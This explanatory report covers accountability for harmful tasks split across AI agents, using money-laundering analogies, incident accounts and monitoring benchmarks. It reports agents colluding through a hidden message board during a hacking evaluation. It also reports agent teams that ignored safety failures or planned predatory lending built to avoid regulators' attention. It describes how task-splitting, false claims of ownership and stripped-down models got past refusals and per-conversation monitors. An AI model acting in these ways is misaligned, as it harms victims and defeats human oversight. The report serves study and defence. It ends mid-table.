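# Tracing accountability through chains of AI agents used as unwitting intermediaries

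## How a harmful task can pass through agents that do not know its purpose

When a chain of AI agents contributes to a harm, tracing accountability means establishing who or what caused the harm (attribution) and who must answer for it (accountability). This is hard when each agent did an ordinary-looking piece of the task and none had enough information to recognise the whole. By splitting a task among several agents, a person can get help that any one of them might have refused if asked outright. Proposals for dealing with such chains take four forms: companies that run AI models could watch behaviour across accounts, someone could verify who stands behind each agent, every hand-off could leave a signed record, or the law could hold a person liable regardless of what information the agents had. Much of this thinking borrows from banks, which have dealt for decades with criminals who split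 payments and send them through the accounts of people who may know nothing of the crime.

### Agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a web search or an email program. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the tool's output becomes part of the conversation before the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The full record of messages is the agent's trace.

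*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies an older legal sense of "agent" to AI. An estate agent acts for a landlord, who is the principal, and a person or organisation that sets an AI agent to work is likewise a principal. Krook adds a party that ordinary agency lacks, the developer, who has already set limits on what the agent will do. In practice, two companies may stand between the principal and the work. The provider runs the model, and the deployer puts an agent built on that model to use. Sometimes one firm does both.

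On larger jobs, one agent often directs others. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic's guide for software developers, recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. An orchestrator plans the work and assigns each piece to a subagent, which carries it out, reports back and stops. Each subagent works in its own context window, the text the model can read at one time, and returns only a distilled result. In one of Anthropic's examples, a review of new program code, one subagent looks for security flaws while others check the tests and the style. None of them needs to know who wants the program or why. Anthropic also warns that details often drop out after several hand-offs, even when everyone means well. Subagents therefore normally do not know what their work is for, and an investigator can infer nothing from that ignorance.

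The final task in a chain can also fall to a person. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents post errands for humans. One posting from February 2026 asked somebody to be at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The errand was presumably harmless, but whoever took it would have learned little beyond the place and time. An unwitting intermediary is any agent, service or person that contributes to a harmful result without enough information to recognise the harm.

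### What makes a task split

Suppose a principal has a harmful goal *h* and issues a series of requests, $q_1$ to $q_k$. The research literature speaks of a "decomposition attack", here a split task, and Pramod and colleagues define it by two conditions:

$$q_1 \cup q_2 \cup \dots \cup q_k \models h \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The symbol ⊨ comes from logic and here means "is enough to accomplish". The requests accomplish the goal together, but none accomplishes it alone. For a monitor, a separate system that reads an agent's activity and flags suspected misuse, the probability that *h* is the aim is close to zero given one message by itself, but approaches one given that message and everything before it. The harmful tasks in the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues use have between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

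A principal can send the requests to one agent in turn or spread them over several. If they are spread, each subagent has its own trace, which shows the orchestrator as the user and nothing above it. No subagent's trace reveals the goal on its own, but the traces together do. Pramod and colleagues conclude that the natural place to watch is the orchestrator's own trace, which contains every request as a sent message. That is sound advice for a company that holds the trace, but no provider holds it if the principal runs the orchestrator on private hardware or hands out the pieces in person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies a further separation, in which the pieces run under different user accounts. Even if a single provider holds all the transcripts, it then has no obvious reason to compare them.

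Both conditions are less clear-cut than the notation suggests. Pramod and colleagues had a language model read 1,164 conversations built from harmful split tasks and mark the first point at which the agent committed to something harmful in itself. Unsent drafts did not count. The model found no such point in 105 conversations. A second model, from another company, read 40 of the conversations and chose the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all. Whether a piece of work is innocent depends a good deal on where the reader draws the line between preparing for a harmful act and carrying it out.

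An invoice fraud makes the positions of the parties concrete. A principal wants the customers of a real supplier to pay that supplier's invoices into the principal's own account. Three agents at two providers each contribute something. One agent at Provider One compiles a contact list of the supplier's customers. Another agent at Provider One, working under a different account, prepares a template for a payment letter in the supplier's name. An agent at Provider Two builds a payment page. The principal puts the pieces together and sends the letters without any agent's help. What each party knows is as follows:

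- The principal knows the goal, all three pieces and where the money will go.
- The agent with the contact list has a request that sales departments make every day.
- The agent with the letter has a request that the supplier's own staff might make. It has neither the list nor the payment details.
- The agent with the payment page has the details of the receiving account, but no letter, and so no supplier's name to compare them with.
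- Provider One holds the list and the letter in two separate accounts. Even side by side, they look like a supplier writing to its customers.
- Provider Two holds the page, together with whatever name its customer gave on signing up.
- The business that receives the letter sees the letter and the page, and could notice that the payee is not the supplier. By then the fraud is under way.

In this example, the name on the letter does not match the owner of the account, which suggests fraud, but each provider has a record of only one of the two. No agent's trace includes the sending of the letters, the act that turns the preparations into a fraud.

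*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar real scheme, in which people sought remote jobs under false identities. They used language models for separate steps of the application, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions, and made the same requests an honest applicant would make.

### Deliberate splitting, collusion and harm without a culprit

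When many agents contribute to a harmful result, someone may or may not have split up a task to produce it. In the plainest case, a principal knows the goal and divides the task on purpose, as the hackers did in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Anthropic's model Claude. Krook compares this organiser to the mastermind of a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan, while the rest of the crew learn what they need for their own part. In such a case, the investigator's task is to trace the chain back to the organiser.

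Collusion is different because the agents themselves have the information. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination between two or more agents that breaks the system designer's intended rules and benefits the agents at others' expense. It includes both explicit messages and tacit coordination that arises from shared incentives. Researchers disagree on how much of this definition is essential. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a looser definition that drops secrecy and intention and requires only joint benefit at a victim's expense. It objects that agents must also communicate in some way, because otherwise they are merely cooperating.

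The events of summer 2026 do not fit these definitions well. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts how OpenAI agents, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and used file names inside a compromised package manager as a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was an outside company, not an agent, and no principal had asked the agents to coordinate. That chain leads back to a developer running a test for which, Anderson notes, its monitoring had been switched off. The remedies lie in how developers train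 agents and which channels they leave open. OpenAI believes that training models to serve as subagents helped make them defer to other agents.

Division of labour can also cause harm without any culprit. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in their scenario if the program misses it. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the data supplied, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one for the other. The same model worked either alone or as a team of one project manager and eight programmers.

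With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with two weaker models only about one and five points lower. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system for safety failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues closed the gap most reliably by having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and giving one agent the authority to change any part of it. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task, so the size of the effect varies by task.

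Older debates about organisations have names for this problem. Krook writes of "many hands", where a company does harm and no single person is clearly responsible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions "responsibility voids", where a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended. The Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* makes the technical point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

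All of these cases can leave much the same outward record, with several agents each doing a part that looks harmless, but they call for different responses. A signed record of hand-offs would show the hospital team's managers exactly which agent did what, but not whom to blame, since each agent had done its job. In a mixed case, one of Krook's scenarios, a user sets a lawful goal but the agent exceeds its instructions and commits a crime, so the chain leads back to a principal who never wanted the result. Tracing is most useful when a principal deliberately split the task, and money laundering offers a precedent for that case.

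### Money laundering and the duties of banks

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look lawful. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) reports that United Nations officials put it at 2.1 to 4% of the world economy. *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering Efforts with Network-Based Algorithms* (Bonato, Chavez Palan and Szava, 2024) describes the three stages of the standard account. Placement gets the money into the financial system, for instance by mixing cash with a restaurant's takings. Layering moves it through a series of transactions until the trail is difficult to follow. Integration returns it to its owner through a purchase or payment that looks legitimate. The ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, objects that this model assumes cash, a fixed order of steps and a reliance on banks, whereas modern schemes may start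 with cryptocurrency and integrate the money at once. The industry still builds its policies around the three stages.

Structuring is the practice closest to a split task. Banks in the United States must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, so launderers divide large sums into smaller ones. In a simulated example from *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025), one account holder splits $19,752 among three others, who receive $8,418, $6,435 and $4,899, and no single payment stands out. According to the FFIEC's *BSA/AML Examination Manual* (2005), a handbook for bank examiners, US rules prohibit structuring transactions to avoid the report. Because the splitting itself is prohibited, an investigator need not find anything wrong with any individual payment.

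Launderers also need other people's accounts to hide the criminal behind a payment. A money mule is a person whose account carries criminal money, knowingly or not. FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US deposit insurer, warns that recruiters often find mules among job seekers by offering remote work as a "payments processor". The FBI's *Money Mules* distinguishes mules by what they know. Unwitting mules believe that they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind to them, sometimes after their own bank has cautioned them. Complicit mules know their role and accept it. People move between these groups, and the wilfully blind generally began as unwitting. The FBI warns that even unwitting mules face prison, fines or community service.

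Anti-money-laundering (AML) practice is the set of laws and methods by which financial firms detect and report money laundering. In the United States, it is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the law firm Willkie's *What is money laundering?* calls a disclosure statute despite its name. Jensen and Iosifidis summarise two duties that banks have under the international recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Banks must know who their clients are and what risk they carry, and they must monitor their clients' behaviour and report what looks suspicious.

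The first duty is called "know your customer", or KYC. The bank asks customers for identity records and about their banking habits, then builds a risk profile and uses it to decide how often to check them again. Under the second duty, software scans transactions and raises alarms. A bank officer reviews each alarm and either dismisses it or files a suspicious activity report, which is a confidential report to the national financial intelligence unit. The bank does not decide whether a crime took place, and it is not allowed to disclose information about the alarm.

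Monitoring for money laundering runs into the same problem as detecting split tasks, with payments in place of messages. A single transaction may give no sign of whether it is laundering, so Jensen and Iosifidis suggest analyzing all activity on an account, or by a client across several accounts. Laundering is also very rare. Huda and colleagues cite a figure of one transaction in 21,000 for some banks.

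Looking across accounts can reveal patterns that rules for single payments would miss. Bonato and colleagues searched about 1.6 million accounts at the Dutch bank Rabobank for money that travelled in a circle within a year, in amounts below $10,000. They found 183 such loops, involving 646 accounts. The loops are candidates for review by the bank's staff, but nobody has shown that they were laundering.

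The table below matches terms from the two fields. The match is only rough, because a provider cannot count tasks the way a bank can count money.

| Money laundering | Chain of AI agents | What the pair have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Launderer | Principal | Knows what the whole is for |
| Bank | Provider | Serves many customers and keeps their records |
| Account | Agent session | Can look ordinary when read alone |
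| Mule | Subagent | Carries one piece, often without knowing its purpose |

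## What incidents and tests show about split tasks

The public record on split tasks in AI is thin compared with the record on money laundering. It consists of a few reports from companies that each held part of the evidence, and some laboratory tests. All four approaches to accountability start from this record but differ in how they address it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 was using Anthropic's model Claude to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

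The hackers built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. A person entered a target, and Claude, acting as orchestrator, divided the attack into technical tasks for subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Software around the model tracked the attack's progress and combined results from many sessions. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times carrying out several operations per second. People's main role was to approve the move from one stage to the next. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

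The operators deceived Claude both by splitting the work and by saying that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to winning Claude's cooperation, so the campaign does not show how far splitting alone would have taken the hackers. This matters for accountability because a provider could in principle check a claim about an employer, but has no claim to check when a subagent receives a task without an explanation.

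Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so the warning must have come from activity that built up over time rather than from a single request. It does not say whether it uncovered the campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions, or whether the activity belonged to one account or several. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, which suggests that its investigators were still finding parts of the operation after they had recognised the attack.

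Anthropic was well placed to see the whole attack because it had records of both the orchestrator and the subagents. Even so, the hackers got into several organisations. Anderson considers this a failure of Anthropic's monitoring for deliberately split tasks. In response to the attack, Anthropic began working on earlier detection and new ways to investigate distributed attacks.

Anthropic could see only what the group did on Claude, not on any other models it may have used. The company suspects that the hackers later passed their access to other teams. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press report, adds that the company has "high confidence" in this. Anthropic's published account names no individual and does not give the evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check it.

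### What attackers left on their own machines

Attackers sometimes leave their own files exposed, which gives security researchers a view that no provider has. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on a collection of prompt logs, which are records that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the user's machine. One machine can hold logs from several providers.

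*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Talos found attackers splitting risky work across sessions and files, and judged this an effective way around the models' safeguards. Talos's clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks, which Oasis Security had already analysed. Hephaestus ran attacks unattended over several months. It used more than a dozen agents with different roles, along with 15 written procedures that each covered one stage of an attack. No agent had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of networks, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos saw little or no sign that any model had objected.

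Many attackers used simpler methods. One of the most common was to claim, without evidence, to own the target system, and the models often accepted the claim. After one model refused, an attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. A refusal late in a split task also does not undo the earlier pieces. In one case, a model had already delivered a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic before its replies showed suspicion of the user.

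The logs come from attackers who carelessly left them behind, and some are incomplete. For one large operation that stole passwords and access keys, Talos recovered the attacker's standing instructions and tools but no conversations. Talos also does not count how many of the attackers split their tasks.

An operator's purpose can be unclear even from a long log. In one set of 64 sessions described by Talos, a Portuguese-speaking operator tested the security of Brazilian websites. Some of the work was in a test environment, and one report carried the name of a security company, so the operator may have been a legitimate consultant. But the operator also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. An investigator who had reassembled every piece of such a task would still need to know what the client had authorised.

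Talos mostly describes the operators by language and skill. It inferred with medium confidence, from notes in French, that the person behind the password thefts speaks French. Another attacker wrote colloquial Turkish, which Talos treats as strong evidence of a Turkish speaker and weaker evidence of someone living in Türkiye. Talos came closest to naming the operator in a bulk-mail operation, where it used evidence from outside the logs. The sender's domain registration named a company that online write-ups had linked to the same site around 2010.

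### The BOSSAI operation in Taiwan

The security company Acronis had a fuller view of one operation. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a system of 12 agents that targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents collected data or gained access at about ten of these organisations. The agents took records of emergency calls from seven districts of Taipei.

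Acronis worked from the attacker's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history. The agents did not communicate with one another, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another. The pasted text would have looked to the receiving agent like an ordinary message from its user.

BOSSAI is only partly a case of unwitting intermediaries. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several asked for proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator supplied none. For the attacks, the operator turned to "abliterated" models, which run on private machines without their original safety training. The operator did not need to hide the purpose from these models, but Acronis found them less effective and prone to mistakes. No provider could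 monitor the attacks, though the providers of the commercial models could have seen the preparations.

Acronis concluded from the files, with high confidence, that the attacker was a single person in Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast. Twelve days after Acronis published, the authorities gave a different account. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*, reports for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that the Investigation Bureau suspects three hackers of setting up BOSSAI. They allegedly sold data about cardiac arrests to undertakers, who could then approach bereaved families before competitors did. Officers searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan on 12 and 13 November.

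The investigation began after a heated argument in September between an undertaker and a dead person's family, according to 詹 (2026), *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster. Police came to the scene, searched the undertaker and made an arrest over a drug cartridge. Prosecutors then traced the case back to three alleged hackers. A court ordered the detention of the undertaker and two of the alleged hackers, and the third is free on bail.

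The two accounts may be compatible, since one person could have run the agents while others found the buyers. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) cautions that nothing yet ties the three suspects to every attack that Acronis recorded, and no court has convicted them. It also reports that Acronis observed 12 days of activity, while the authorities date the first attacks to April. The server gave Acronis a detailed record of the agents' actions, but the company could only presume that the motive was money. The authorities started with someone who allegedly profited from the data, as a money-laundering investigator might start with whoever ends up with the cash.

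### Asking for the whole task and asking for the pieces

Laboratory tests can compare a split task with the same task requested all at once, which real incidents do not allow. The underlying finding dates from 2024 and is the title of a paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) credits that paper and a later one by Glukhov and colleagues with demonstrating the problem in language models, and extends the work to agents that can use tools.

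The DecompBench test contains 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a simulated office with databases, messaging and file storage, and each task involves an average of 2.6 of these services. A language model split each task into three to nine pieces, six on average.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested whether the pieces looked harmless by running all 1,522 through three guard models, which are language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. They submitted each piece without the rest of its task. The three models classified 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the pieces as safe. A human reader who labelled a sample of 150 pieces agreed with each model at least 94% of the time.

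Seven agents then attempted every task twice, once whole and once in pieces. The researchers cleared the conversation after each piece to imitate an attacker who uses separate accounts. They recorded a refusal if the agent declined any piece, and a completion only if the final result passed every check for the harmful outcome.

| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
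|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten of the whole tasks but at most one in six of the split ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, seldom refused either version. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks most often and completed fewer of them than the other closed models, but refusals explain only about a third of Sol's failures and a quarter of Opus 5's. In the rest, the agent tried and made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking, so the lower completion rates are weak evidence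 of better safety. Sol, Opus 5, GPT-5 and GLM-5.3 were each tested only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

The researchers also gave the whole tasks to a small abliterated model, which didn't refuse any of them but also didn't complete any. The tasks were too difficult for it, which helps to explain why an attacker would go to the trouble of getting pieces of the work from a capable commercial model. The BOSSAI operator ran into a similar limit with local models.

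The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the DecompBench tasks to be split into harmless pieces. They also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older test that spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns. On that test, splitting reduced GPT-5-mini's refusals from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its completions from 32.6% to 48.5%. These changes are in the same direction as those on DecompBench but much smaller, so the DecompBench figures are best read as results for tasks that suit splitting.

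The guard models' results are also slightly more encouraging than a rating of about 97% harmless suggests. Each guard flagged between 41 and 53 of the 1,522 pieces. If every flagged piece came from a different task, a guard would have raised a warning on 16 to 21% of the tasks. This is an upper limit, because several flagged pieces may well come from the same task. How useful the warnings would be depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a guard wrongly flags, and DecompBench contains no ordinary office work on which to measure it.

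In one respect, the test was easier to observe than many real chains would be. The agent forgot each conversation, but its files and database changes stayed in the simulated office for the next piece of the task, so anyone running that office would have had the whole sequence in one place. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the pieces are split between two providers and come together on the principal's own computer. Kothamasu and colleagues leave defences, including monitors that read across accounts, to future work.

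### How common split tasks are

Laboratory tests do not show how often people split harmful tasks. A completion rate of 68% measures only how often attempts succeed in a simulated office, on tasks built for the test. Kothamasu and colleagues also chose the mix of crimes in DecompBench, where audit tampering and financial crime make up almost half of the tasks. They acknowledge that the test may not capture how real attackers behave.

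Incident reports cannot show how often attackers split tasks. They over-represent attackers who carried on long enough to be noticed or who left their files exposed. If someone splits a task carefully, each provider sees what looks like normal work, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that splitting is rare. But attackers have less reason to split a task if a simple false claim works, and Talos found that it often does. One attacker in its collection sketched a plan for one AI to direct several AI workers, but Talos found no evidence that the system ever ran.

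A provider would need to review a sample of its ordinary traffic to estimate how common split tasks are, and even that would miss tasks whose other pieces went elsewhere. This matters because the rarer split tasks are, the more innocent customers a monitor will flag for each case it catches.

### Agents that coordinated, and teams that lost sight of the purpose

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so knowingly. OpenAI's researchers gave details at the Black Hat security conference in August. Anderson recounts that the agents called themselves a "swarm" and used attack methods that other agents had posted on their hidden message board. They seem to have looked for other agents mainly after getting stuck on the test. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report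 or stop the attack.

One agent had written down that it was following its peers, so a monitor that read one agent at a time would have had evidence to find. Monitoring was switched off, so we can't tell from the incident whether a monitor would have found it. OpenAI was also using models with weakened refusals for hacking tasks. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories during separate test runs. Some used accounts that other agents had created, so an investigator who assumed that each account belonged to one agent would have misread the record.

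Teams can also do harm that nobody planned, as in the hospital software test. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one, and on all 12 the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics.

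The widest gaps covered nearly the full range of the scale. In one job, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Both used Claude Opus 4.1. The single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It also included compliance plans designed to minimise regulators' attention.

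Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, focused on those jobs and did not consider the client's overall problem. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the messages or left the senders out of later conversations. An investigator who found these specialists doing routine work towards a harmful plan might infer that the bank had asked for predatory loans, when it had asked only for better margins.

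Changing the reporting structure had little effect on the gap in ethics, but the choice of model affected it a lot. The gap was much smaller on the consulting jobs with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Models from other companies also showed a smaller gap, although they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude less closely to begin with.

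## The view that providers should watch behaviour across accounts

If every piece of a split task looks harmless, a monitor that reads one piece at a time won't detect anything wrong. Any evidence is in the combination, and apart from the principal, the company that runs the model is often the only party with more than one piece. Banks monitor transactions for the same reason, since structuring is visible only when somebody adds the payments together.

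Monitoring by providers also does not depend on the principal's honesty. The GTG-1002 operators lied about their employer, and many of the attackers in Talos's collection claimed without evidence to own their targets. A monitor can still compare what accounts do, and it can interrupt a task before an agent finishes the last piece. The few requests that belong together are hard to find among a vast number of unrelated ones. Researchers began with the easier case, in which all the requests come from one user.

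### One user's requests, read together

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues start from what a principal gains by splitting a task. They assume a principal with access to two models: a weak one that refuses nothing, and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. They define "misuse uplift" on a set of harmful tasks *T* as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

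Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the principal completes with the strong model's unwitting help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the difference is zero, the strong model has added nothing. A test of easy tasks therefore cannot measure uplift, because the weak model already completes them all.

Brown and colleagues built a harder test. They had a language model write thousands of questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and several strong models answered in the same way. About 1% survived, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. On these, the weak model did about as well as guessing. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them, but the principal reached 50.6% by splitting the questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3.0% and 46.0%.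 The uplift was smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them. The results show strong models contributing to answers that they would have refused to give, though fifty multiple-choice questions are a narrow measure of real harm.

Brown and colleagues next tested whether a monitor could recognise the pieces. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.60 on the pieces of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing. Training on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for jailbreaks, so the pieces remained harder to recognise.

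Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory. Their first version read a user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. It worked if half of the requests were harmful, but a user who asked enough harmless questions in between could push the harmful ones out of view. The second version keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest:

1. A guard model scores every request that the user makes.
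2. The system stores up to 30 requests with the highest scores from the user's whole history.
3. Whenever the user sends a new request, a language model reads the stored list from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user as a whole looks harmful.
4. If so, the system refuses the user's later requests.

When the larger model, Llama 3 70B, read the list, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users, but with the small, specially trained guard model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Memory seems to help most when the model reading it is good at working out how the items fit together.

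The harmless users in this test were hard to tell apart from the harmful ones, because their requests were questions on similarly alarming subjects that models answer freely. That makes 0.86 a better result than it may look. But Brown and colleagues drew each user's history at random from a pool of requests, so the test measures whether suspicion builds up over time more than whether a monitor can reconstruct a particular plan. Even with the better memory, diluting the harmful requests with harmless ones raised the false-positive rate considerably.

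A more basic limit is that the defence works only if the provider can tie the requests to one user. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined principal could move between accounts, though opening each one costs something and the switching may itself look odd. In the invoice fraud described earlier, a memory for each user would have stored the contact list and the payment letter separately.

### Joining activity from different accounts

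*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a 2026 study that shares its lead author with the 2025 benchmark, drops the assumption that an attack comes from a single account. Brown and colleagues first built an attack for testing monitors. A weak orchestrator model receives the goal and gives narrow pieces of it to stronger subagents in separate accounts, and the monitor has access only to the subagents' side. On difficult exercises from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, the weak model solved none alone and 37 to 40% with the subagents' help.

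A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught about a fifth of these attacks at modest false-positive rates. It caught nearly every attack that kept the pieces in one conversation. This suggests that the monitor missed attacks more because the pieces were spread across conversations than because the task was split.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues propose is "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier activity and judges new activity together with it. It is also "online", meaning that it works while requests arrive and can refuse one before the agent acts. It handles each request as follows:

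1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of earlier conversations with similar embeddings from any account. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and moves its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
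4. The cluster stores the request and its score, leaving out duplicates.
5. The system sends the request for closer review in two cases: if its own score is high, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions. For the second case, several stored conversations must each pass a minimum score, and the highest scores must add up to more than a set threshold.
6. A language model reads the new request beside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

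Weak signals accumulate in the fifth step. Suppose the threshold is 2 and five conversations from five accounts each score 0.45. A standard monitor would let all of them pass, but their sum is 2.25, so the cluster goes to review. The reviewing model is instructed to work out whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to give more weight to a pattern across sessions than to repetition within one. It is also instructed to treat the scores as hints and not to refuse a request merely because the conversation mentions software vulnerabilities.

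This design needs each piece to look at least a little suspicious. In the invoice fraud, the contact list and the letter both name the supplier, so the system might well put them in the same cluster. But both are ordinary office work with scores near zero, so their total would not trigger a review. Even if it did, the reviewing model would find nothing wrong, because the receiving account's details are at another company. The argument that only the collection can be suspicious is right, but this monitor can gather evidence only if some of it appears in the individual pieces. Brown and colleagues expect that some usually will, because the pieces inherit subtle features from the goal they serve.

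Speed matters as much as accuracy, since a provider cannot make every customer wait while it searches its records. Brown and colleagues break the cost of handling one request into three parts, which in simplified notation are

$$\text{cost} \approx s + k\,(dM + M\log M) + qR.$$

Each request costs a fixed amount *s* for the standard monitor, plus an amount for comparing it with the clusters and ranking them, plus *R* for a review if there is one. *M* is the number of clusters, *d* is the length of an embedding, and *k* is a constant. The switch *q* is 1 if the request is reviewed and 0 otherwise.

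A provider can reduce computation by comparing each new request with clusters of conversations instead of individual ones. If it had sorted a million conversations into 5,000 clusters, a new request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Sorting everything again for each request would take far more computation, because the work grows with the square of the number of conversations. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took roughly as long as they did with the standard monitor.

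### How much the wider view helped

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless traffic, mostly recordings of agents writing software or using websites, and repeated the test five times with different traffic. Both monitors used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

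| Harmless traffic for each unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught (recall) | False-positive rate |
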